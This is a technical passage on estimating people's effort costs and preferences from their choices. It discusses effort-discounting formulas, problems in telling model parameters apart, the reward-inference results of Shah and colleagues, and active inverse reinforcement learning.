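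There may be no cost function that makes all of one person's behaviour optimal. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a simple example. Someone travels from A to B by way of C, which is optimal only if AC + CB costs no more than AB. On another day she travels from A to C by way of B, which is optimal only if AB + BC costs no more than AC. Both can hold only if CB + BC costs zero or less, which is impossible if every leg costs something. She must have made a mistake or had another reason for one of the detours.

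Morales and colleagues look for costs that make as many of the observed plans optimal as possible. In one version, they start from an approximate cost function and change it as little as they can. A learner could estimate effort costs the same way, starting from the average person's costs and adjusting them only as far as the individual's choices require.

### Assumptions that the evidence supports

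The following formula allows for most of what the effort studies have found:

log-odds of accepting = a + bM − kEˢ − mMEˢ

As before, a is the acceptance bias, b is reward sensitivity, k is effort sensitivity and E is effort as a share of the person's capacity. The exponent s sets the shape of the curve, and m lets effort scale the reward as well as subtract from it.

The exponent should be allowed to exceed 1, which makes the curve concave, because most studies of force find concave curves. Fixing it at 2 is reasonable for grip force when data are scarce. But in Klein-Flügge and colleagues' study, the sigmoid explained more choices than the hyperbola for only 18 of the 23 participants, and mental effort has no standard curve.

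Measuring effort as a fraction of each person's maximum keeps weakness from being mistaken for unwillingness. A grip of 100 newtons is 25% of maximum for someone who can produce 400 newtons and 50% for someone who can produce 200. If both have a parabolic k of 5, the grip lowers the reward's value by 0.31 for the stronger person and 1.25 for the weaker one. A learner who measured effort in newtons would conclude that the weaker person minds effort four times as much. The choice of scale matters less for predicting one person's choices, because a k fitted to that person can compensate for it, but it matters a great deal when comparing people.

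The sensitivities and the bias should vary from person to person, because lasting differences between people explain most of the variation in how much effort they choose. One small daily adjustment is probably enough to account for good and bad days, although it isn't clear whether it belongs in b, k or a. Jaffré and colleagues' retest suggests that a learner fitted to someone's choices last month should give less weight to the old k than to the old b.

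A separate acceptance bias is necessary because some people are reluctant whatever the offer. In Valton and colleagues' study, this was the only parameter that differed between people with and without a history of depression. Leaving it out also distorts the fitted curve. Suppose a man loses 2 units of value as soon as any effort is required, plus 3E² for an effort of E. At full effort (E = 1) he loses 5, so a learner that fits a plain parabola, kE², to that point would set k to 5. It would then predict a loss of 0.2 at an effort of 0.2, when the real loss is 2.12. Because so much of the loss comes at the start, a learner without a bias term might also mistake his concave value curve for a convex one.

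The learner should test whether effort subtracts or scales, because that choice made the largest difference in the example of the three learners. In the formula, a reward of size M loses (k + mM)Eˢ, so effort only subtracts if m is 0 and only scales if k is 0. The learner needs offers with several reward sizes to separate k from m, as in Białaszek and colleagues' questionnaire. With b set to 1, a k of 30 and an m of 0.08 predict losses of 36, 62 and 270 złoty for the largest number of squeezes. Their median respondent lost 32, 74 and 270, which is a fair match. Effort may therefore both subtract and scale, although the falling value of extra money could also play a part.

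### The price of flexibility

Each extra parameter needs more data, and two parameters can sometimes have the same effect on a model's predictions. That is why Valton and colleagues had to hold one of the two effort terms constant in the best of their 70 models.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* gives a clear example of the same problem. This 2024 paper considers people who aim at a target and tend to fall short. In one of its models, a person minimises

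w × (distance missed)² + (1 − w) × (distance moved)²

For a person who minds effort and sees the target clearly, the best move covers a share w of the distance, so with w at 0.8 she stops at 8 when the target is at 10. A person who doesn't mind effort but wrongly expects the target to be closer might also stop at 8. In 100 simulated datasets, estimates were poor when both the effort cost and the expectation were unknown, and fixing one of them at its true value made the estimates much more accurate.

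Researchers can find such problems in advance by running simulations like those of Jaffré and colleagues, as Mehrhof and Nord did for all nine of their models.

Shah and colleagues tried the most flexible approach, learning the person's whole way of deciding from data. This is impossible without any assumptions, because someone who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. So they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the learner knows the true rewards in some tasks.

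The simulated people moved around a 14 by 14 grid in which some squares held rewards or penalties, and the learner was given 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, a neural network used 7,000 demonstrations to learn how each kind of person planned, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The averages below cover six kinds of simulated person, one optimal and five biased, with and without random noise in their actions.

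| Learner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |
| network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| network, learns how the person plans | 87% | 92% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases, but this holds only for people without noise. The exact planner scored 9 points higher for them, while the learned planner scored 44 points higher for noisy people, and real people are noisy. The version that assumed near-optimal people instead of known rewards averaged about 85%, but it scored close to zero when the researchers didn't first train it on optimal behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) later scored close to the maximum on this benchmark by training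 a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, though it still needs examples where the true rewards are known.

Effort researchers already have such examples, because they pay people known sums. A learner could fit someone's effort costs on paid tasks and use them to infer how much the person values a charity. This works only if the costs carry over from one task to the other. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, and for effort it is doubtful, since people's ratings of imagined efforts barely predicted how they squeezed a handle. The paid task should therefore use the same kind of work as the unpaid one.

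Choosing observations well can reduce the data needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses the conditions in which it observes someone. It cycles through every available condition until its estimates are reliable enough to guide it, then picks the condition where it has most left to learn. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. When the person doesn't behave as the algorithm assumes, the paper's guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal. For effort, the most informative choices are usually close to a person's indifference point and cover several reward sizes and effort levels.

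Response times can add information with little extra work. In a perceptual task that Xing analysed, they could be used to tell how far apart two options were, which isn't possible from a single choice. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) notes that including them also makes the estimates of decision models more reliable.

If it's still unclear from the choices which formula is right, a learner can keep several and report the range. In the earlier example, a woman who gives up 20 to do a full-effort task values the goal at at least 25 or at least 40, depending on the formula. Someone deciding whether to spend 22 on helping her reach it can go ahead under either formula. If helping her would take 30, the decision depends on the formula, and it would be worth first offering her paid work at similar stakes to see which one fits.
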